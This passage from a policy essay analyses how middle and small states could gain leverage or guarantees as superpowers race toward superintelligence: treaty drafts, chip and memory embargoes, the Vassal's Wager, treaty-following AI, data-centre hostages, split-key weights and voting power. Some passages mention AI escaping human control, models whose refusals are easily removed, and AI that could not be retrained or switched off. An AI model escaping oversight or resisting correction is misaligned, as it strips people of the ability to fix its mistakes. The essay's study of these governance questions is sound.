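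| An end date | Each protective action must end when the threat does, but the treaty has no end date |

The draft is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one important way, because it applies the same prohibitions to the two leading states as to everyone else. That counts against the view that it is simply a plan for domination. But those two governments would judge their own cases, so the rules might not be enforced equally. MIRI's other draft would do much better on equal treatment because it has an elected council and no vetoes.

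Iraq shows why evidence matters. Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of 1998, after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors, as a precedent for protective actions. In 2003 the two countries invaded Iraq, claiming that it still had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. UN inspectors had asked for more time. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

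A state about to attack may not want to publish its evidence, because that could reveal how its spies obtained it. It could instead show the evidence to an independent panel, which would hear the accused state and publish a conclusion. Enforcers will object that they can't wait, and sometimes that may be true, for example if a laboratory with plenty of chips has found a much better algorithm. But when the threat is a data centre still under construction, there should be time for a hearing before an attack.

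Whether a response is proportionate would be easier to judge if the draft dropped its presumption and matched each response to what a project could plausibly produce. Kenya's Swahili model might then justify a request for information but not sabotage. However, inspectors can't reliably estimate a model's abilities before training. As a compromise, the draft could keep the presumption for decisions about inspections and chip sales, and require evidence of danger before any use of force.

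If members paid every country that gave up a dangerous project, some countries might start one to get the money. Members could pay for damage from mistaken attacks and guarantee a supply of chips for hospitals and other ordinary uses without creating this incentive. The payments would give attackers a reason to check their facts, and the guaranteed supply would make chip denial less harsh for people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

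The end date is the hardest test to satisfy. If the treaty expired after ten years, a government could prepare in secret and start training as soon as it ended. If members had to vote to renew it, the vote might fail while the danger remained. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty's history suggests that members lose much of their influence once they agree to an unlimited term. The treaty could keep the training limits in force indefinitely but let the special powers of the United States and China lapse unless most other members renew them.

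Those powers would matter most towards the end of a successful halt. Once researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe, a state could hope to control it, so the argument that nobody gains by building it would no longer apply. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would then decide between themselves who could build it first.

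## What leverage do states without frontier AI have?

Other states can contest that decision only if they control something the two superpowers need, and some do. Companies in Europe and East Asia make machines, materials and memory chips that American data centres depend on, and most of the world's customers live outside both superpowers. But a country that cuts off these supplies or access to its market may hurt itself more than anyone else.

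### Who holds what

| Asset | Main holders | Why it is hard to use |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | The Netherlands, with German optics; Japan | The most advanced machines contain American parts |
| Advanced chips | Taiwan, South Korea | Both rely on American military protection |
| Memory and materials | South Korea, Japan, Germany | The sellers need American customers |
| Energy and data-centre sites | Canada, the United Arab Emirates, the Nordic countries | American companies supply the chips and software |
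| Large markets | The EU, India, Japan | Their own firms want the AI |
| Talent | India, Germany, the United Kingdom | Researchers can move abroad |
| Regulation | Mainly the EU | Washington may retaliate |
| Nuclear deterrents | Russia, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea | Few would believe a threat to use them over AI |

Governments often overlook the leverage they have in the AI supply chain. Liu and Turobov divide that chain into 137 elements and find that national policies tend to mention finished products, such as language models, but not the materials, packaging and networking equipment behind them. For instance, China is the largest producer of raw silicon, but Germany and South Korea purified about 69 percent of the silicon for China, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026).

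An asset gives a middle power leverage only under three conditions, which Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, draws from interviews with former American and Dutch officials:

1. The leading power can't easily replace the asset.
2. Losing it costs the leading power more than withholding it costs the owner.
3. The owner can withstand retaliation for long enough to get what it wants.

China met all three in 2025. It sharply cut critical mineral exports to most countries, and Washington retreated from technology controls it had treated as non-negotiable, according to Teer (2025), an analyst at the EU's security research institute. No middle power has done anything comparable over AI.

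### If the Netherlands stopped selling machines

ASML, the Dutch company that makes all the world's extreme ultraviolet machines for printing advanced chips, easily meets the first condition. It builds about 70 a year. Suppose the Dutch government tried to slow an American developer by refusing export licences for new machines.

If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's chipmaking machines, a frontier AI developer would notice nothing at first, because its chips come mainly from TSMC in Taiwan, which would keep using the machines it already has. The shortage would appear when new factories were due to open, probably a year or more later. The Netherlands could act faster by recalling the ASML engineers who maintain the machines in customers' factories. Replacements would lack the experience that some repairs require, so chip production might begin to fall within months.

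No substitute for Dutch chipmaking machines is ready. The Japanese company Canon has worked for years on stamping circuits onto silicon, but the stamps still wear out. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a study of how states would behave in a race to superintelligence, predicts that the superpowers will build their own supply chains in "a handful of years". Until then, a Dutch embargo could be a serious obstacle.

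Washington could respond much sooner. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for the machines, so the United States could stop ASML from building more. It could also block ASML's sales to other customers under its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) notes that less than 1 percent of ASML's €32 billion revenue in 2025 came from Europe, so the company couldn't survive on sales there.

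The retaliation might come in an area unrelated to chips. When the United States wanted the Netherlands to restrict sales of older ASML machines to China, it brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations, according to IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*.

Those negotiations, between 2022 and 2024, are the best available test of Dutch leverage. The Netherlands gained some time. ASML kept shipping the machines to China until January 2024, and China's share of its sales rose from 14 to 29 percent in a year. But the two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked the licences soon after Washington learned how much ASML was shipping. None of the former American officials Dylan interviewed said that fear of Dutch retaliation had stopped them from imposing the rules unilaterally. They mentioned President Biden's commitment to alliances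 instead.

This evidence is indirect, because the Dutch government never tried to deny anything to American customers. A government that expected superintelligence to kill its citizens might accept losses it would never accept in a trade dispute. But an American administration that cared less about alliances would have less reason to be patient. A bill now before Congress would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American export controls, and the Dutch have sent a trade delegation to lobby against it.

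An embargo would also affect only one side of the race. ASML already can't sell its most advanced machines to China, so refusing them to American suppliers would mainly help China catch up. A government that wanted to slow both superpowers would need another way to restrain China.

### If South Korea stopped selling memory

Withholding memory would affect a developer sooner, because making AI processors requires a steady supply of it. High-bandwidth memory, the fast type that sits beside the processor, comes mostly from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. The other main producer is Micron, an American company.

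Suppose the Korean companies make four-fifths of the supply, and South Korea halts exports for six months. An American developer has 100 units of computing power and has been doubling it every nine months, so it expected 159 units by the end of the embargo. With only a fifth of the new chips, it has about 112. It would normally have reached that level after a month and a half, so the embargo has set it back roughly four and a half months.

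That is a substantial delay, but the developer might avoid most of it. It may have a stockpile, and the US government could direct Micron's memory chips to the leading AI companies, leaving hospitals and smaller firms with too few.

South Korea would find it harder to protect itself. Brookings expects that even a peaceful effort by middle powers to build their own AI would invite American pressure. The United States could attach conditions to exports of AI processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors or use its security relationships as leverage. Pressure over security would be especially frightening for South Korea, which relies on American troops and nuclear weapons to deter North Korea.

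Even a successful embargo would encourage American companies to build more memory factories. *The Limits of Leverage* compares using such an asset to a bee sting, because the owner may be able to use it only once. A credible threat of an embargo may therefore be more useful than the embargo itself.

### Rules as leverage

The EU's influence comes mainly from its market. When the EU introduced strict data-protection rules in 2018, many companies found it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run two systems. This is called the Brussels effect, in which one large market's rules become the standard for others.

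AI companies may find it easier to treat Europe separately under AI rules than they did under data-protection rules, though Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about this. One side argues that data-protection rules forced companies to rebuild the systems that stored and processed data, whereas a company can sell the same AI model everywhere and write extra documents for Europe. The other side points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains safety measures that apply to the model itself, so a developer that signs the code would have to pay for a separate European version if it wanted to drop those measures elsewhere.

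In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht considers the code's safety chapter an effective tool but doubts that the EU could enforce it once it became burdensome. A frontier company could ask the US government for help and threaten to withdraw services that European firms need. He also thinks the Brussels effect works best when technical officials write the rules and few politicians are watching. AI is now too prominent for that, and Washington watches closely for foreign attempts to regulate American companies.

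Leicht's other objection concerns domestic politics. He thinks that when campaigners ask their country to use scarce bargaining power to restrain American developers for a global benefit, they become less credible on matters their government could deal with, such as defending against AI-enabled crime and preparing for job losses. He and Dean Ball propose a more national ambition in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), arguing that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

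Schwab and colleagues examined what twenty jurisdictions had enacted by 30 July 2026 in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating AI, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen had provisions in at least three areas. Eleven covered all four, but only five had more than one provision in each.

The provisions are weaker than that coverage suggests. Only a small share have legal force, and three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions concern what people do with a system almost four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities usually can't act until someone misuses it. Four-fifths of the responsible bodies received their mandates before general-purpose AI was a concern.

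These findings don't show that confronting developers fails, because so few governments in the study have tried it, though Leicht could take them as evidence that middle powers are unwilling to. Schwab and colleagues think governments can close many of the gaps domestically, without waiting for an international agreement. Companies would find a requirement to evaluate their models harder to ignore if several large markets imposed it than if only one did.

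### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) assumes that states fail to agree on preventing dangerous AI. Once AI does most AI research, the country with the best system improves it fastest, so its lead keeps growing. The race can then end with one superpower dominating the world, with AI escaping human control, or with a war that a superpower starts because it is about to lose the race.

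Middle powers have little influence over which of these happens. The chip-making countries could delay a project, but probably not for long enough. A nuclear-armed state could threaten to use its weapons, but it would be hard to say exactly what would trigger their use, and the state could not try a milder version of the threat first.

A middle power might therefore make what the study calls the Vassal's Wager, supporting one superpower in the hope that it wins and then respects the middle power's sovereignty. The wager succeeds only if the superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war, and then chooses to leave its ally alone even though the ally could no longer resist.

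Staying neutral does not remove these dangers, since a neutral country would suffer from a war or an uncontrolled AI too. To compare the two choices, suppose that neither disaster happens. Let p be the chance that the ally wins, and a the chance that it then respects its partner's sovereignty. Let r be the chance that the rival, if it wins, respects the sovereignty of a country that backed its opponent, and n the chance that the winner respects a neutral country. Alliance is the better choice if:

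pa + (1 − p)r > n

If p is 60 percent, a is 70 percent and r is 20 percent, the left side is 50 percent. The country should then stay neutral if it thinks the winner would be more than 50 percent likely to respect a neutral state.

Nobody knows these probabilities. An ally also receives benefits during the race, such as military protection and access to AI, and for many American allies, neutrality would mean giving up protection they have had for decades. The wager is therefore less foolish than its name suggests. Its main defect is that it doesn't prevent a loss of control, and a country that supplies its ally with chips and data centres may hasten one.

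### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

In a later plan, the same researchers proposed that middle powers start a binding agreement against superintelligence themselves. Members would accept limits and inspections like those in MIRI's draft treaty, then press all other states to join.

The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Until then, a government could sign without imposing sanctions or provoking a superpower on its own. By a rough count, the EU and India together would meet both thresholds. Without India, the population threshold would be hard to reach. The twenty countries that launched the Norwegian-Finnish appeal have only about 6 percent of the world's people.

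The pressure would increase in stages:

1. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
2. If an outsider pursues dangerous AI research, members strengthen the export controls and add targeted sanctions.
3. If it continues, they impose broad embargoes and eventually cut it off from their economies altogether.
4. In extreme cases, they treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence, which existing law does not clearly give them.

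The agreement would specify in advance which research triggered each response, so outsiders would know what to expect. Members would act together, making it harder for an outsider to single one out for retaliation.

The plan relies on the superpowers' rivalry to bring them in. If China joined, for example, it would keep its trade with the members and help isolate the United States. Each superpower would therefore have a reason to join before the other. As the coalition grew, staying outside would become more expensive, as it did with the Montreal Protocol.

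However, the first superpower to join would have to stop its own work on superintelligence while its rival was still racing. Joining would be attractive only if the coalition could stop the rival too. The planners also accept that economic pressure may fail once a government believes it is close to winning, so the coalition would have to form early, when fewer governments may believe in the danger.

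Leicht attributes the proposal to the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, and praises its honesty about how much force the goal would require. But he thinks members would have no good way to back down and much to gain by defecting. Washington could offer South Korea better access to AI, or threaten its security, while leaving other members alone. One of the planners has conceded that the first version did not deal with this and has suggested heavy penalties for defectors. These might keep members in but would also make countries more reluctant to join.

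Members would also have to restrict imports of the world's best AI services if neither superpower had joined when the agreement took effect. A government would need to be very worried about superintelligence to defend that policy to its voters.

### Working with the superpowers

Other strategies would keep at least one superpower as a partner. They aim to protect middle powers' interests and would not necessarily stop superintelligence.

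Forethought assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence and that the United States may come to produce almost everything the world sells. The first step in its plan is to preserve as much economic and military power as possible in other countries. Middle powers would host data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI, buy shares in AI companies, and build factories and robots. They would also adopt AI widely, so that cutting them off would be expensive for the companies.

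AI needs factories, brands and skilled people to create economic value, and many of these are outside the United States. If AI companies also compete on price, much of the profit may go to the owners of those assets. A middle power could then stay prosperous without building a frontier model. The later part of Forethought's plan, which would bind a future winner, depends on promises made in advance.

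Forethought suggests that if Washington refused access, middle powers could threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. The threat would be hard to carry out because American law already covers many of those products, and the United States could stop supplying parts before China could offer equivalents. Forethought acknowledges that few politicians would consider the idea today.

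Brookings proposes that middle powers share the cost of computing power, research and large training runs, while each country keeps control over how it uses the results. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, ports and similar systems, where buyers may care more about who controls the software than about its price. Japan has a possible starting point in Noetra, a project with 44 investors that develops AI for robots.

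The best part of this plan is that it uses money governments already spend. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, while the EU's latest programme for large AI computing centres offers up to €10 billion of public money. If governments promised to buy a share of their systems from the pooled effort, companies could borrow against those contracts to build the products.

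Pooling would reduce dependence on the United States but not end it. Noetra itself plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Brookings also opposes using lithography or memory as a threat, because that would invite the confrontation it wants to avoid. Washington may also object to the coalition. In August, Reuters reported on a draft American letter warning countries in the Pax Silica supply-chain initiative not to join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations.

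A more ambitious version would be to build a frontier model. Leicht told the interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 that allied democracies could build one for about $500 billion over four years, using roughly three million advanced Nvidia chips. They could afford it, but they would need American chips and, at first, American coding agents. He doubts they will do it, and expects every six months of delay to add $100 billion to the cost.

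Chatham House, a British think tank, describes four routes for states without frontier AI: specialising in part of the supply chain, sharing resources, dealing with several suppliers, and aligning with one superpower. Its example of alignment is the United Arab Emirates, which stopped seeking technological independence in exchange for American investment and privileged access to American models. The country could negotiate good terms because it had money, energy and a useful location to offer.

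Aligning with a superpower is quick and relatively cheap, but the smaller state must accept its ally's changing priorities and may lose access to the rival's technology. Chatham House recommends written guarantees, local experts who can evaluate foreign systems, and a plan for leaving. These precautions make sense for ordinary AI, but if the ally built superintelligence, the smaller state might have nowhere else to go, and alignment would become the Vassal's Wager.

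Some countries try to avoid choosing a side. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan benefits from investment by both sides but is in a "very precarious spot". If Washington enforced the exclusivity in its draft letter, Kazakhstan might have to give up one of its memberships.

| Strategy | What a country needs | Main risk |
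|---|---|---|
| Treaty without the superpowers | Many partners and tolerance for retaliation | Members defect before a superpower joins |
| Staying relevant (Forethought) | Industry, capital or data-centre sites | The leader no longer needs them |
| Pooling (Brookings) | Large public budgets and trusted partners | Members disagree, or Washington objects |
| Alignment (Chatham House) | Something one superpower wants | The superpower changes its mind |

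Pooling and preserving economic power seem the most useful first steps, because they would help even if superintelligence never arrived. They would also help governments withstand retaliation if those governments later pressed for a treaty. But if a country waits until it feels strong enough, the superpowers may already have bought the chips they need.

### Which assets will last

Talent may be the first source of leverage to lose value. If AI can do most AI research, a country gains less by having good researchers. It will still need people who understand the systems well enough to question what companies say about them.

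Control over chips matters most while developers are still expanding. An embargo has little effect on a data centre that already has its chips, at least until they wear out or become obsolete. The superpowers are also likely to build alternatives, and AI may help them do it faster. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea therefore have strong leverage that they may need to use, or trade for guarantees, within a few years.

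The leverage that states get from their markets could weaken more gradually. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that if foreign AI companies automate much of a middle power's economy, the country will lose diplomatic leverage. Its firms would have more to lose from a dispute with those companies, and the income it could tax might move abroad. The EU's power to regulate would decline too, since companies obey its rules largely to keep its customers.

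Leverage from physical assets should last longer. Even a highly capable AI system needs electricity, minerals and factories, and a new medicine still needs clinical trials. Countries that can test and manufacture what AI invents may become more important for a while. Advanced robots could eventually reduce that advantage, once they have been built.

Nuclear weapons may keep their value longest, unless AI makes it possible to locate or disable them. They are also the least flexible form of leverage. France could credibly threaten to use them if another state tried to conquer it, but hardly over a company's training run. Britain's position is weaker because it depends on the United States for its missiles.

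The ability to check claims about AI impartially might become more valuable as AI grows more dangerous. The United States and China can't easily check each other's claims, so they may need a third party to test systems and certify the results. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes this as an opportunity for South Korea, Singapore and India. This role depends on the superpowers wanting their claims checked, but it requires technical skill and a reputation for fairness rather than a monopoly.

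Few small states have any of these assets. The 47 countries and territories in Liu and Turobov's study include Luxembourg, Bolivia and Qatar, which exports the helium that chip factories use. They do not include Kenya or any Caribbean or Pacific island state. A small country with cheap electricity could host a data centre, but the foreign company that owned the chips could switch them off remotely.

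Barbados has no factory or mine that frontier developers depend on. It could join the middle powers' treaty, but it would add only about 0.003 percent of the world's population towards the 20 percent the treaty needs.

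## Can promises made in advance protect states that fall behind?

Barbados can't build superintelligence or stop the United States or China from building it. But Barbados could ask both countries to promise now that whichever builds it first will respect Barbadian independence and share some of the gains. Such a promise is useful only if the future winner has a reason to make it and to keep it later.

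### A bargain before anyone knows who will win

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that both superpowers might agree, before they know which of them will control superintelligence, that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. Their reason would be that a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources is worth more to them than a 20 percent chance of all of it. The paper calls this opportunity a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing a society's rules without knowing your own place in it.

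Suppose, for example, that a state values a share x of everything at √x, so each addition matters less than the one before. A guaranteed 20 percent is then worth √0.2, or about 0.447, while a 20 percent chance of everything and an 80 percent chance of nothing is worth 0.2 × √1, or 0.2. A guaranteed share s is worth the same as that gamble when √s = 0.2, so the state would accept as little as 4 percent in place of the gamble. In general, the smallest guaranteed share it would accept is the square of its chance of winning everything.

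| Chance of winning everything | Smallest sure share worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 95% | 90% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.01% |
| None | Nothing |

If the United States had an 80 percent chance of winning and China had 20 percent, the United States would need a share of at least 64 percent to accept a deal and China would need at least 4 percent, which leaves 32 percent to bargain over. But if each believed its own chance was 80 percent, they would need 128 percent between them and could not agree. The amount left to bargain over also shrinks as one side pulls ahead, and it reaches zero once one side has won.

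The square-root rule assumes fairly mild caution, scoring 0.5 on the usual scale of risk aversion, whereas American federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. Suppose the loser of the race would keep 1 percent of the total. A state with a 20 percent chance of winning would settle for as little as 7.8 percent under the square-root rule, and as little as 1.6 percent under the guidelines' assumption. However, the guidelines describe how people value money, and a leader who wants to dominate a rival may care most about the part of the total that a compromise gives away.

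### States with no chance of winning

The last row of the table matters most for small states. A country that can't win has no chance of winning to give up in exchange for a share, so the superpowers could divide everything between themselves without offering it anything. Even a middle power with a 1 percent chance could claim only a hundredth of a percent on this argument. Rawls's veil of ignorance would protect the weakest because nobody behind it knows who they will be, but real governments, such as that of Barbados, already know which country they govern.

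Smaller states therefore need some other reason for the superpowers to include them. A few can offer chips or data-centre sites, but the rest would depend mainly on goodwill. This is their position in Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China jointly control AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. The post says this arrangement isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI, but calls it "a nice gesture".

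### Why a winner might break its word

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed how two states can fail to keep the peace even when both would prefer it and each understands the other perfectly. He called this a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but no higher authority can hold it to that promise. Its rival may attack now, while it still has a chance, because it fears the terms it will have to accept later. In Fearon's model it attacks if:

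δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

In this formula, p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war today, p₂ is its chance from next year on, c is what a war would cost the rival, and δ is how much the rival values next year compared with this one. Suppose δ is 0.9 and everything in dispute is worth 1 a year, or 10 in total. If the rising state's chance of winning is about to rise from 50 to 95 percent, the rival attacks unless war would cost it more than 35.5, three and a half times the value of everything at stake. If the chance will rise only to 55 percent, the rival never attacks. The danger therefore comes from large, sudden shifts in power, and superintelligence might cause the largest yet.

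Small states have faced the same problem. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny Finnish islands to help defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it could not trust him not to use the islands to press for more. The Soviet Union then invaded.

Governments usually have some reason to keep inconvenient promises, since other countries can stop trading or cooperating with them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that a decisive strategic advantage would, by definition, put its holder beyond such penalties. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents could survive superintelligence, that holder would still have to be careful with nuclear powers such as Russia or France. This would protect a state without nuclear weapons, such as Barbados, only if a nuclear power were willing to take risks on its behalf.

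*Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries, adds that paying a large sum in advance would prove little, because a government that planned to dominate others would also pay it to avoid being attacked before it was ready. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but it has to exceed everything the winner could gain by doing so. Even if the promise is sincere, a later leader may not keep it.

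Adversaries may need only partial reassurance, for long enough to catch up. Barbados won't catch up, so it needs a promise that lasts indefinitely.

Fearon does suggest that a rising state can solve this problem by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, which it may want to do if that prevents an attack. Several proposals for AI would do this in different ways. They appeal to the United States mainly as protection against countries that could start a war, so small states would benefit only if the protection also covered them.

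### AI that refuses to attack other countries

The second stage of Forethought's plan for middle powers would build the promise into superintelligence. The system would help the United States become as rich as it liked but would refuse to help it attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought's optimistic argument is that Americans would give up little, because seizing other countries matters little to them, and would gain those countries' cooperation in return.

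*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) describes an AI agent that would carry out its government's instructions except where they violated a particular treaty, checking each goal and action against the text before proceeding. Maas and Olasunkanmi think such agents could make promises to share the benefits of AI nearly irrevocable. They also give a reason to want these agents even without superintelligence. Human officials who receive an illegal order may refuse it, leak it or worry about prosecution, and treaties would lose that protection if governments replaced those officials with obedient AI agents.

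AI agents that obey the law could still do some of what small states fear. Suppose the treaty they had to follow were the UN Charter, and a president ordered them to disable another country's power grid, claiming self-defence. The United States made a similar claim in 2025, when it partly justified its strikes on Iran as the defence of another country. An agent that accepted the president's account would carry out the attack, while one that rejected it would be deciding a question of war by itself. If the president instead ordered an embargo, the agent might find nothing illegal, since international law mostly allows countries to stop trading.

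The technology is also unreliable. The proposal assumes that an AI system can reflect on a legal question and then refuse, which *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies as a technical gap. Users often get models to do things the developers tried to prevent, and anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's refusals.

Besides checking how a model behaves, foreign inspectors would need to know that nobody had altered it, that no secret model lacked the restriction, and that the model would not help build an unrestricted successor. They would also have to consider weapons that people could use without AI, including those based on technology an AI had helped invent. Forethought compares the task to predicting who would win a civil war, because the inspectors would have to be sure that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower the AI that kept the promise.

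For the promise to be truly binding, Americans would have to be unable to retrain the system, switch it off or replace it. That would be bad for everyone, including Barbados, because nobody could correct any mistake the developers had made in the system's values. Forethought expects a gradual handover of control instead, with no clear point at which people could no longer take it back. This is safer, but it means that for a long time the promise would be only as reliable as the government that made it.

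### Inspecting the rules for government AI

As a more modest step, Forethought suggests that middle powers demand to see the model specifications for powerful AI in the US government. Developers write these documents to set out how a model should behave. *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes that the specifications require models to respect sovereignty. It also proposes a public procedure for changing the specifications, audits if anyone removes the requirement, and access to models without it for as few people as possible.

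Inspectors would have to confirm that the published document was the real one, that the model in use followed it, and that no agency was using another version. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special hardware and build a data centre, checked by both sides, that could run tests without revealing private information. Inspectors might then be able to examine a model but not copy it. A small state with no specialists could send someone to a joint team. Otherwise, it would have to trust a neutral country's report.

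Such promises are most likely to fail because of a secret military programme. The US defence secretary can limit reports on some programmes to a few leaders and staff of congressional committees. *Demonstrating Restraint* recommends ending this exception for weapons that AI helped to create. But a government that hides a programme from most of its own legislature is unlikely to show it to inspectors from a smaller state such as Singapore.

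Publishing the rules would still be worthwhile. It takes little effort, and if a later president deleted the passage on sovereignty, other countries would find out while they might still have time to respond.

### Data centres as hostages

Plan A relies on the United States and China each threatening the other's data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives an example in which the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would work only while they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the other superpower. If Chinese monitors found that the United States had broken the agreement, China would stop the messages and destroy the American data centres.

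The monitors would have very little time. Plan A pauses improvements in AI software but lets the world's computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would let AI improve itself about five times faster. If the deal collapsed, self-improvement that would once have taken a year could take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Monitors who needed three days to be certain might be too late, and the United States could have copied its model weights elsewhere by then.

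China might also decide not to carry out the threat. The United States would retaliate, so both would lose their data centres and much of the industry that depended on them. Each would keep some chips in storage, but China's computing power would fall from about half that of the United States to about a tenth. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy.

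Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, warns that such exposed data centres would tempt governments to seize them or strike first. He also objects that the plan treats the host countries as convenient locations. China, not Mongolia, would decide whether to fire missiles at the data centres in Mongolia.

*Demonstrating Restraint* describes a version that gives the host country more power. The United States would place many of its chips in a country where it had little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Someone would have to verify that the United States did not have enough chips elsewhere to manage without the ones in the host country, and the host would need a reliable way to learn of a violation. The United States could also try to take the chips back by force, though it would have to attack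 the host and its original target at the same time.

It is hard to say how large a deposit of chips would be enough. A loss that would be ruinous today might be trivial to a country with superintelligence, so the deposit would have to grow as AI improved.

### Sharing control of the weights

In Forethought's Intelsat-style project, unlocking a model's weights would take six of the nine parts of a key, so four founders could keep the weights locked by refusing. If Barbados held one part, it would need three allies to block the unlocking.

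The countries holding the key would have to verify that nobody had kept a complete copy, which is difficult because copying a file leaves the original in place. They would also need to watch the computers that ran the unlocked model and check that no member was using its answers to train another. A member with enough chips could avoid the arrangement by training a new model alone, so a split key also needs a limit on training elsewhere. It gives the most protection before any member is strong enough to force the others to hand over their parts.

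### A share of the wealth

Some proposals focus on money or access. A government could buy shares in AI companies, as Forethought recommends, or negotiate a guarantee that its companies and armed forces would get frontier models on the same terms as American ones. A windfall fund would collect part of the profits above some very high level and distribute it among countries. Of these options, the fund would suit Barbados best, because Barbados would not have to pay to take part.

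Even a small share of world output could leave other countries richer than they are today if the total grew enough. Forethought imagines the United States producing 99 percent of the world's output. If total output had grown a hundredfold by then, the remaining 1 percent would equal everything the world produces now. Other countries currently produce about three-quarters of that, so they would be about a third richer on average, even before receiving any dividends.

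But shares and contracts are claims that somebody else has to honour. The US government could block the dividends, and in June 2026 it showed how quickly it could interrupt access to models. Under the square-root rule, a promised share s that the winner will honour with probability q is worth the same as a guaranteed share of q²s. A promise of 5 percent with a one in five chance of being kept is therefore worth the same as a guaranteed 0.2 percent. Barbados should prefer any share above 0.2 percent that it can have now and keep.

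That favours benefits that arrive early and are hard to take back, such as power stations, medical factories, trained staff, and models that a country can run on its own computers. In Plan A, countries other than the United States and China would hold 45 percent of the world's computing power by 2040, compared with 12 percent before the deal. That computing power would be a much more secure benefit than a promised dividend, although their data centres, too, could be destroyed if the deal failed.

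Wealth without control would be worth having if the leading country kept superintelligence safe and generally obeyed the law. But it would not prevent a careless launch, and dividends would be worthless if the system escaped human control. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for explaining how the superpowers could destroy each other's data centres but including almost nothing on how they would make decisions. For countries that are only observers, this omission matters more than the size of their dividend.

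Recipients could at least ask for control over the wealth itself. A windfall fund could start collecting money before anyone built superintelligence, invest it in several countries, and let the recipients elect its trustees. Congress could not then cancel the fund by changing its mind, though a government with a decisive strategic advantage could still take whatever it wanted.

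## How could small states gain a voice in the rules?

Barbados would have a vote if the recipients of a windfall fund elected its trustees, and it would also have one in several of the institutions that researchers have proposed for AI. But under some voting rules a small member's vote can never change the result, so it gives that member no influence over the decision.

### When a vote has no effect

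Suppose a council has five members with 45, 35, 10, 5 and 5 votes, and a proposal needs 60 votes to pass. The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965, measures a member's power by how often it turns a losing group into a winning one by joining it, counted across every possible group of supporters. Each member's share of the total count is its share of the power.

Every winning group must include the largest member, because the other four have only 55 votes between them. The largest member needs at least 15 more votes, which it can get from the member with 35 alone, or from the member with 10 and at least one of those with 5. That gives 11 winning groups. The largest member is decisive in all 11, the second in 5, the third in 3, and the last two in 1 each, for a total of 21. Their shares of power are therefore 11/21, 5/21, 3/21, 1/21 and 1/21.

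If a proposal needs 70 of the 100 votes, the largest member, which has 45, needs another 25. The three smallest members have only 20 between them, so they can't replace the member with 35, and the two largest can pass anything without them. The three smallest therefore have no power over the result, even though they hold a fifth of the votes.

| Votes needed | Member with 45 | With 35 | With 10 | With 5 | With 5 |
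|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 17% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| 60 | 52% | 24% | 14% | 5% | 5% |
| 70 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Of the four thresholds in the table, only unanimity gives the smallest members more power than a simple majority does, so a high threshold does not always protect them.

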